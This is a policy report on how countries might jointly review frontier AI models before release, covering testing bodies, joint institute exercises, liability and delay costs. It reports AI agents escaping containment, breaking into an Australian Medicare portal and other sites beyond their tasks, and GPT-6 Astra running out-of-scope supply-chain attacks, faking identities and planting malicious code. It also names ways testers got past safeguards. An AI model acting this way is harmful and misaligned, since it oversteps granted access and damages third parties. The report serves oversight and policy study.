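# Reviewing frontier AI models across borders before release

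## What review before release means, and who does it now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models. These models can write text and software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, most in the United States and China. When a company launches a new model, people in much of the world can start using it within days. Pre-release review means that someone other than the maker examines the model before it is released.

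When a model is reviewed before release, the reviewer is often the home regulator, an agency of the maker's own government that answers to its own public. But the release can affect other countries that had no part in the review. At a UN summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, discussed the case of an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) hacking a bank in her country. She said the company behind the agent should have to pay, and complained that small states often get no say in rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

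A standing forum, meaning a permanent body with regular members and procedures, could let countries like Barbados take part in the examination. There is little evidence from AI so far on whether such a forum would find anything that the home regulator had missed. Financial supervisors, aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and the managers of the internet's address system have more experience with several parties examining the same product or project.

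### From training to release

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Training starts with very large amounts of text and continues in further rounds. Some of these use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. After training, the developer measures what the model can do and looks for dangerous abilities. It also adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and decides who gets access. These steps overlap a good deal. Staff may use the model while colleagues are still testing it, and the developer may train it further after a bad result.

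An outsider who reviews a model during training sees an unfinished product, but can still examine the developer's plans, intermediate copies of the model, and the barriers that keep it away from outside systems. Events in 2026 made the case for reviewing this early much stronger. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An Australian government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Both incidents happened during testing, before customers had the systems, so Australia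 had to deal with an effect of an unreleased model.

American agencies responded in October with a list of voluntary practices for developers. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should carry out a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and go ahead only when their leadership is satisfied. The list also includes using independent external auditors, but the company still decides whether to proceed.

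Internal use comes next, and it can be heavy. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* notes that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic, its maker, merged into its codebase. The same article cites a report by the news site Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, though this is hard for anyone outside the companies to check. The coding figure, which comes from Anthropic itself, is enough to show that a reviewer who arrives just before launch will miss a period in which the model was already doing real work.

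Many developers then give a new model to selected customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both do this for advanced hacking-related abilities. The company verifies users' identities, monitors them and can cut off their access. This is a useful time for a reviewer to examine the model, because it is nearly final and few people have it. But as Biometric Update points out, each company sets its own criteria for trusted users. If it picks only domestic firms, people in other countries learn little from the trial.

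After public release, a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because anyone may hold a copy and nobody can recall them all. For open-weight models, only review before release can prevent harm.

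### Testing, reading the evidence, consulting and licensing

People use "review" for at least four activities that differ in what the reviewer does and what happens afterwards, and these are easy to confuse. For example, the headline of SecureWorld's May 2026 article, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), sounds like it announces a legal duty, but the article describes voluntary agreements that let a government centre test models.

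In testing, the reviewer runs the model and observes what it does. Libnanews' *Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls* says that a useful test has to establish which version the tester examined and under what conditions, because a model can do more with software tools than when it only produces text. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes give the US centre a copy with reduced safeguards. Such a copy shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, but testing whether they hold requires the version that the public will get. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers found that they could get round the safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

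Reviewing the developer's evidence is closer to an audit. The reviewer reads the company's own test results, risk assessments and security arrangements and judges whether they support its conclusions. The EU's AI Act leans on this approach. Article 55 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to run their own evaluations, including simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In the United States, six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An audit costs less than fresh testing and can cover things that no test of the model would reveal, such as how well the company protects the model's weights. But an auditor who only reads the company's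 evidence will rarely find a problem that the company never looked for.

Consulting others about a release means asking those it may affect what they expect, and giving them time to answer before anyone decides. They don't need access to the model to contribute. A central bank, for example, knows how its country's payment system tends to fail, which a testing laboratory abroad probably does not. The decision remains with the developer or the home regulator, who may owe the others only a reply. There is no regular cross-border consultation of this kind for frontier AI. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian daily Delo, reports that Chinese officials have visited China's laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, but those talks were between a government and its own companies. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes,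 in a November paper summarised by Biometric Update, that developers confidentially notify a regulator before they release a model with serious hacking ability. His plan would involve a regulator early, but notifying a regulator is not the same as consulting the affected countries.

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, wants something like this at the international level. Libnanews describes his proposal as an authority modelled on drug control, to which companies would bring evidence of a model's benefits and harms before marketing it. Drug regulation also shows that one body need not carry out all four activities, since companies run the trials and regulators mostly read the results to decide whether to grant a licence.

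Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require developers to show covered models to the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to examine them and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Lawyers call a fixed waiting period of this kind a standstill. It falls short of a licence, which would prevent developers from releasing a model until the government approved it.

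### The bodies that do this work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. AISI describes itself on its website as a research organisation within a government department, which is different from a regulator. Its directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the same website.

Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has recently changed its name again. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, its parent agency, gives the new name and the centre's mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and run evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had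 completed more than 40 assessments, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to take part. AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts its annual budget at 10 million dollars, about an eighth of AISI's, while Delo reports 15 million for CAISI and nearly 90 million for AISI.

Under the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises makers of general-purpose models on behalf of all member countries. It is the only one of these bodies backed by binding law.

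The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government testing bodies, some of which have run tests together. DSIT (2026), the British department that houses AISI, says AISI shares good practice with other countries' research bodies through the Network, among other channels. This cooperation covers how to test models, and the Network does not rule on their release.

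China has no equivalent central body, according to Delo. Several ministries and agencies have authority over AI companies, and the government has not yet decided who will test the most advanced models before release.

As of early December 2026, no standing international forum reviews frontier models before release, although proposals for one multiplied during the autumn. The Bridgetown summit ended with a request that governments work out a common framework within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the closing text a political appeal and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Britain hopes world leaders will ratify an agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, but even that agreement might not create a forum.

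### Who would sit in a forum

In a forum of governments, only states are members. Companies may supply documents and answer questions, but they don't take part in the deliberations. A multi-stakeholder forum gives companies, researchers or civil society groups a place alongside governments, sometimes with a vote. A third kind of body is run by companies themselves. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September, a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay that modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

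The main argument for including outsiders is their expertise. In China, according to Delo, some of the agencies with power over companies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a model. A forum that included both could combine the experts' skill with the agencies' authority. The argument against is that participants bring their own interests. SecureWorld observes that companies that volunteer for testing also help define what "safe AI" means, and that fear of AI attacks sells security products.

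Commercial interests would still have influence even if companies were kept out. CAISI's mandate includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An official with that mandate would come to an international forum with a position on how much the forum should be able to do.

### What to ask of any review

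Comparing an aircraft certification with a test of an AI model takes a fixed set of questions.

- Who takes part, and do the countries that may bear the effects have a place?
- What do the participants see: the product itself, the maker's file on it, or a summary?
- When do they see it, and can the maker still change the design at that point?
- What power do they have? They might be able to comment, to delay, to set conditions or to refuse.
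- What did they find that one regulator had not found?
- Whose interests prevailed when the participants disagreed?

The question about findings is the hardest to answer. A joint review may report a serious fault that the home regulator was about to report anyway, and a review that finds nothing may or may not have been thorough. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what the home regulator knew and when.

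The participants in the voluntary American arrangement are the developer and agencies of one government. The agencies can see the model itself for up to 30 days before other partners get it, but they cannot forbid a release. Outsiders currently know very little about what the agencies find. A White House official said in August that the administration had finalised its tests of hacking ability, but gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI abruptly stopped publishing its safety reports, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials have since told AP that the centre was asked to report informally to a White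 House office. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or suppressed in deference to the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

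## How a joint review can find what one regulator misses

A home regulator can let through a release that harms another country because it doesn't know about the harm, which may depend on a language, a payment system or a law that nobody on its staff has studied. Or it may know about the harm but have no reason to count it, since the people affected don't vote for its government. Adding reviewers helps if the regulator doesn't know about the harm, but if it knows and doesn't count it, the reviewers also need some way to change the decision.

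### Effects that cross borders

A cross-border spillover is an effect of a model's release on people or institutions outside the country that oversees its developer. Some spillovers are much easier than others to foresee from the home country.

The most obvious kind of cross-border incident is an AI agent acting on a computer in another country. In 2026 OpenAI's agents did this on Australian government websites and on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in ten years. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

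People can also use a model in one country to attack or defraud people in another. A home regulator has its own reason to test for this, because the same criminals could target its citizens.

A model may work worse abroad. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and government institutes have begun to test for this together. Advice that is sound under one country's law can also be wrong under another's.

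Another risk is that foreign hospitals or banks may build services on a model and lose them when the company or its government withdraws it. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 cut off users everywhere for 18 days. No test of a model will reveal this risk, so a reviewer has to know who abroad relies on the model, and for what.

### What other reviewers bring

Foreign reviewers know things about their own countries' languages, infrastructure and laws that the home regulator would have to find out. In August 2025, ten months before the Medicare breach, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reported an expert survey in which 80 per cent rated Australia's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents as inadequate. The group campaigns on AI safety, and the experts gave poor marks on all five threats they considered, so the result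 was hardly a prediction of the breach. But the breach broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and an American reviewer would have had little reason to look for that gap.

Reviewers who use different methods tend to miss different things. Most testers examine a model directly, but the researchers who documented the DSEwiki episode, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Transluce, a research lab, worked from data on the open web. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity on other government sites but could not clearly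 attribute it to OpenAI, because it was working from traces left outside the company.

It is less clear that the wiki researchers found something OpenAI had missed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff. If the employees are right, the researchers made the episode public but did not find it first.

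A second look at the same evidence can help too, even without a new method. OpenAI's systems had a record of the Medicare run from June, but the company recognised what had happened only in August, when it reviewed old training incidents after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Outside reviewers who accept each other's conclusions lose this benefit, as aviation authorities largely did when they relied on American findings about the Boeing 737 MAX.

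Finally, a forum can give affected countries standing, a recognised right to object and get an answer. This matters most when the home regulator already knows about the harm. Without standing, a government can still complain, but usually after the event and through whatever contacts it has.

### How many flaws a group finds

Suppose four reviewers examine a model independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. If a flaw that one reviewer misses is no harder for the others to find, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Together, they would therefore find about 76 per cent of the flaws.

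Now suppose that all four reviewers read the same dossier from the developer, and that half of the flaws left no trace in it, so nobody can find them. Each reviewer finds 60 per cent of the other half, which is 30 per cent of all the flaws, as before. But together they find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49 per cent.

| Number of reviewers | Found if independent | Found if all read the same dossier |
|---|---|---|
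| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

When reviewers share a dossier, the fourth adds about 2 percentage points to the group's chance of finding a problem, compared with 10 when the reviewers are independent. With a shared dossier, that chance cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many reviewers are added.

Changing what one member looks at helps far more. If one of the four is replaced by a reviewer who gathers evidence separately and has a 30 per cent chance of finding any flaw, whether or not it left a trace in the dossier, the group finds 63 per cent of flaws, even though the new reviewer is no better than the others on average. This is a reason for a forum on AI to let some members test the model or collect reports from their own country while others read the developer's file.

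More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of four independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound models, at least one of them will object to about 19 per cent. That rate is tolerable when an objection only prompts another test, but if any objection can stop a release, the forum will hold up nearly one sound model in five.

### When the home regulator knows and releases anyway

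The numbers in this example are invented, and the units don't matter. A release brings the home country a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, and causes a harm of 9 in another country. A safeguard would reduce the home country's net benefit by 2 and cut the harm in the other country to 3. For simplicity, the other country gets no benefit from the model.

| Decision | Home country | Affected country | Total |
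|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without the safeguard | 6 | −9 | −3 |
| Release with the safeguard | 4 | −3 | 1 |

A home regulator that counts only domestic effects compares 6 with 4 and releases the model without the safeguard, even if it has perfect information about the harm abroad. A forum that only advises the regulator will not change that decision unless ignoring the advice would harm the home country by more than 2, for instance by damaging its foreign relations.

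A forum that maximises the total would require the safeguard and approve the release, for a total gain of 1. If every country has a veto, the affected country blocks the release, because it gets none of the gain and loses 3 even with the safeguard. Every country then ends up with 0, so the total is 0 instead of 1.

Vetoes may still be reasonable. The total gain of 1 combines a gain of 4 for the home country with a loss of 3 for another country that never agreed to it, and a government has good reason to reject a procedure that does this to its people. The home country could resolve the objection by paying the affected country between 3 and 4, which would leave both better off. The affected country would also consent if it gained more than 3 from using the model itself, which is quite possible for a product used all over the world. But harm is hard to measure, and a country that can block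 a release has an incentive to overstate its losses. If a dozen countries held vetoes, the bargaining could easily use up the small gain.

Liability would produce the same outcome in this example without any forum. If the home side had to pay for all harm abroad, it would be left with 6 − 9, or −3, if it released without the safeguard and 4 − 3, or 1, if it released with the safeguard, so it would add the safeguard out of self-interest. This is close to what Mottley asked for in Bridgetown. Liability only works if the victim finds out about the harm, can show who caused it and has a law to invoke, and much of that was missing in the Australian case.

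### The Medicare portal, June 2026

OpenAI was running an unreleased model in an internal training and evaluation environment. The model's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia.

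Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. These details come from OpenAI's later email to the agency, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes in a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent did view credentials, and the discrepancy has not been resolved.

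OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company formally notified his government. OpenAI emailed the notice on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

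Australia's own defences had not detected the intrusion. Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited to learn more of the facts, but now thought it better to warn with partial information.

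No Australian authority took legal action. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a time limit and a possible criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent such behaviour. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that a new regulator would oversee security during development as well as deployment. Albanese plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027.

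### Could a review at release have caught it?

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the model was still unreleased when it got into the portal, so a review at release could not have prevented the breach. Such a review might still have discovered the incident, or caught the tendency behind it before customers got the model.

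The incident would have been hard to discover. OpenAI did not know about it until August, so a dossier it prepared in July would have left it out, and four governments reading that dossier would all have missed it. They could have asked for the raw records instead. OpenAI says it is using about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data, at more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Thirty days at that rate would cost 15 million dollars, which matches or exceeds the published estimates of CAISI's annual budget. A forum could search a sample of the runs for much less, but it might miss a single bad one.

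The tendency looks easier to spot. A tester could give the agent a research task that needs figures missing from public sources, let it reach a mock website with a security hole, and record whether it breaks in. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, recommends similar testing in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. She argues that evaluations should examine how an agent approaches a task as well as whether it completes it. The behaviour also occurs outside laboratories. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), highlighted a case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list.

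However, an American regulator could have run this test without Australian help. It had reasons to, since OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. Australian officials also couldn't have pointed to the hole in the portal, because they didn't know about it. And if the panel had tested only the public version, the safeguards on that version might well have blocked the break-in, and the panel would have seen nothing wrong.

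A review before the June run could have addressed the cause of the breach. An outsider would only have needed to ask whether agents in training and evaluation could reach live websites, and what would stop them from breaking into one. Once OpenAI knew about the breach, a standing forum could have shortened the delay without examining anything, by giving the company a named contact in each government and a deadline for contacting them.

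### What delay costs

Every review makes the people who would benefit from the model wait. To estimate roughly when the wait is worth it, suppose in the invented example that a successor replaces the model after a year, and that the model's benefits and harms build up evenly until then. A 30-day review removes about 8 per cent of the release's value. For a release that does no harm abroad, worth 6, the loss is about 0.5. For the harmful release, a review that leads to the safeguard raises the total from −3 to just over 0.9, a gain of about 3.9.

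If the review catches every such harm, it is worth the delay when at least one release in nine carries one. If it catches only 49 per cent, as the four reviewers with the shared dossier did, the threshold rises to about one in five. Extending a perfect review to 60 days raises it nearly as much. The real share of harmful releases is unknown, but the comparison shows that weak reviews are hard to justify if they are also slow. It also assumes that someone adds up the effects across countries, and the home country loses from the delay every time.

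Delaying a model's release can make people less safe as well as inconvenience them. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a software vulnerability and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If his round figures are anywhere near right, defenders badly need early access to models that can find holes in their systems, and a standstill that applies to everyone would delay that access. Letting a vetted group of defenders use the model during the review would reduce this harm, but each additional government or company with access is another place from which someone could steal the model.

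A forum also has to consider that, during the wait, customers may move to a rival whose government does not take part, and the rival's model may then cause the harm. A standstill on public release alone would not stop the developer from using the model internally.

If affected countries hear about a release at the start of a standstill, they can use the time to patch systems, warn banks and hospitals, and decide whom to call if something goes wrong. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia needed five days to confirm one vulnerability, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A 30-day standstill would have left three weeks after that.

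## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Government institutes have tested frontier models together since 2024. The American and British institutes began by testing two models before their release. The Network has run three exercises among its ten members, but these were mostly practice in testing together, and the first two used models that anyone could already download.

### The American and British tests of 2024

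In April 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which later became CAISI and AISI, agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's blog. Their first joint results were for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes as running "separate but complementary tests", which covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit research group, so the model had at least three outside testers.

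The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw significant shortcomings in the results for both biology and safeguards. It was struck by how well the model did in biology once it could use bioinformatics tools. In the safeguards tests, the American institute used a second language model to grade the answers, and the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the grader's instructions. This kind of automated grading later caused the Network considerable trouble.

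According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They published their results on 18 December, 13 days after the release, compared with 28 days for Sonnet. The developers could have acted before release on what the institutes told them, but people in other countries learned of it only after the models were in use.

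The developers took part voluntarily, so neither institute could have stopped a release, but the institutes could still persuade a company to fix problems. OpenAI later said its work with the two institutes had led to real improvements in security, citing joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse as an example. This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to invent weaknesses in its products.

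The two tests are the closest AI has come to a joint pre-release review. Britain took part as a foreign government with no authority over either company. The tests don't show what the second government added, because when each institute uses its own tests, a difference between their results may come from the tests or from something one institute missed.

In July 2026 the two institutes again worked together, testing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. This time neither institute was the home regulator, and a comparison with American models is of fairly little use for judging what the release might do in other countries.

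### The Network and its members

The Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, they agreed to change its mandate and give it a new name without the word "safety", according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom became the coordinator.

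Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, with company leaders and civil society groups present, and completed the Network's first guide to good practice. The guide explains how outside testers can choose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), make results comparable and bring out everything a model can do. In a companion article, France's institute recommended that testers with limited resources first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. No release decision depended on any of the Network's three exercises.

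Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for further exercises and found none published by October 2026.

### The three exercises

The pilot ran in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published that July. They used three existing benchmarks: GSM8K for school mathematics, SQuAD2.0 for reading comprehension, and MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. According to NIST's published account, current models probably score too highly on the first two for the results to be very informative. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a benchmark together, and their experts met every week to compare findings.

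The second exercise, published in February 2025, had one part on languages and another on hacking. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. A language model scored the answers and people then checked them. Japan translated the material and also ran tests, and Australia ran separate tests in Mandarin. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij et al., 2026), has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Britain led the hacking part, and France supplied a benchmark for it from its own collection.

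In July 2025 the Network published a third exercise, on agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages and used two models as agents and two others as judges. Britain led the part on hacking, and only Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran those tests. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah et al., 2026) explains that the members were mainly interested in the problems of testing agents, and less in how the models scored.

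Adan and colleagues worked out from the published reports what each member had done in the three exercises.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
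| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pilot's report names only the three leaders, so the table may understate what the others did.

### Weaknesses in some languages

In the pilot, Llama's general ability was much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise found gaps in safety too. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Sometimes a model added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Kenyan staff annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis.

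This exercise is the best evidence so far that foreign reviewers can help with AI. A tester who reads only English could count refusals in a translated test, but would struggle to notice that an answer with a proper warning still contained something dangerous. The exercise shows that somebody needs to know the language, but a forum is only one way to get that knowledge, since many countries could hire a Swahili speaker.

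Kenya contributed more to the agent exercise, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents needed for them. France was the only other member outside the leadership to add new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own rules.

### When graders disagree

Testing in ten languages produces far more answers than people can easily read, so the institutes used language models as graders. In the second exercise, the automated grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu, at 15.0 per cent.

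Grading agents was harder, since a grader has to follow a whole series of actions. Human reviewers and automated judges disagreed 15 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on which model did the judging, and in most risk categories they disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while they worked. If that swayed them towards agreeing, they would have disagreed even more often without it.

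Grader errors can greatly inflate the apparent rate of unsafe answers. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers in some language are unsafe, and that the grader misjudges 15 per cent of both the safe and the unsafe answers. It will correctly flag 8.5 per cent of all answers and wrongly flag another 13.5 per cent, so the model will appear to give unsafe answers 22 per cent of the time, more than twice the true rate. If the grader is wrong 41 per cent of the time, the apparent rate will be about 43 per cent, barely higher than the 41 per cent that a perfectly safe model would score. People make mistakes too, so a grader that disagrees with a person isn't always wrong, but a regulator could not base a release decision on the second grader.

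Having several teams helped expose some of these problems. In the agent exercise, South Korea changed the size of the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. France gave the automated judge different instructions and added its own measures. An institute that used one judge with one set of instructions would have got a single figure and could not have seen how much it depended on those choices.

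A careful institute can make such checks without partners, though. AISI found in its own work that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the technology appears to be advancing.

### Taking part without running the tests

Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya's role shows how a country can join an evaluation without gaining any say over it. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, model access and money it needs. Between the second and third exercises, Kenya gained some authority over design, but they found no evidence that it gained any over those resources. It had no documented way to repeat its fraud tests on a new model or start a test by itself.

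They also looked at twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and found the same pattern in several. African teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing never reached more than partial independence. The researchers admit that this is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also can't tell whether Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or was content with the arrangement. Canada, a rich country, didn't run any either.

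Dividing the work this way is sensible if the aim is one good report. Singapore had a platform that worked, and ten institutes with ten platforms would have had much more to reconcile. The arrangement is less suitable for a review meant to protect the participants. A country that works from another institute's output will miss whatever that institute missed, like the reviewers in the earlier example who all read the same dossier. The country also depends on the lead institute to take its concerns seriously. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the model, the lead on at least one part of the exercise and the right to publish, which seems a reasonable minimum for a standing forum.

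### Whether this counts as review before release

Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were all public when the institutes tested them, so the first two exercises are not evidence that a group of governments can catch a problem before release. The third exercise was not designed to inform a release either. None of the African projects documents access to a model before its release, so their findings also came after the developer had decided to release it.

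Joint testing would also have to become faster. The pilot ran over October and November with only three institutes and three ready-made benchmarks, while the American order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Writing and translating the questions in advance would save time, but developers may train their models on the questions if the institutes publish them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, makes this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* and argues for questions that no model has seen. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold sensitive test material. A forum would need to keep such material secret among ten or more members, most of whom would want to use it.

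### GPT-6 Astra: what AISI found alone

AISI has done much more with unreleased models on its own. In 2026 it examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave the model a simulated security test with a defined scope and watched whether it attacked anything outside that scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people build into their own products.

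Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. It posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and it delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

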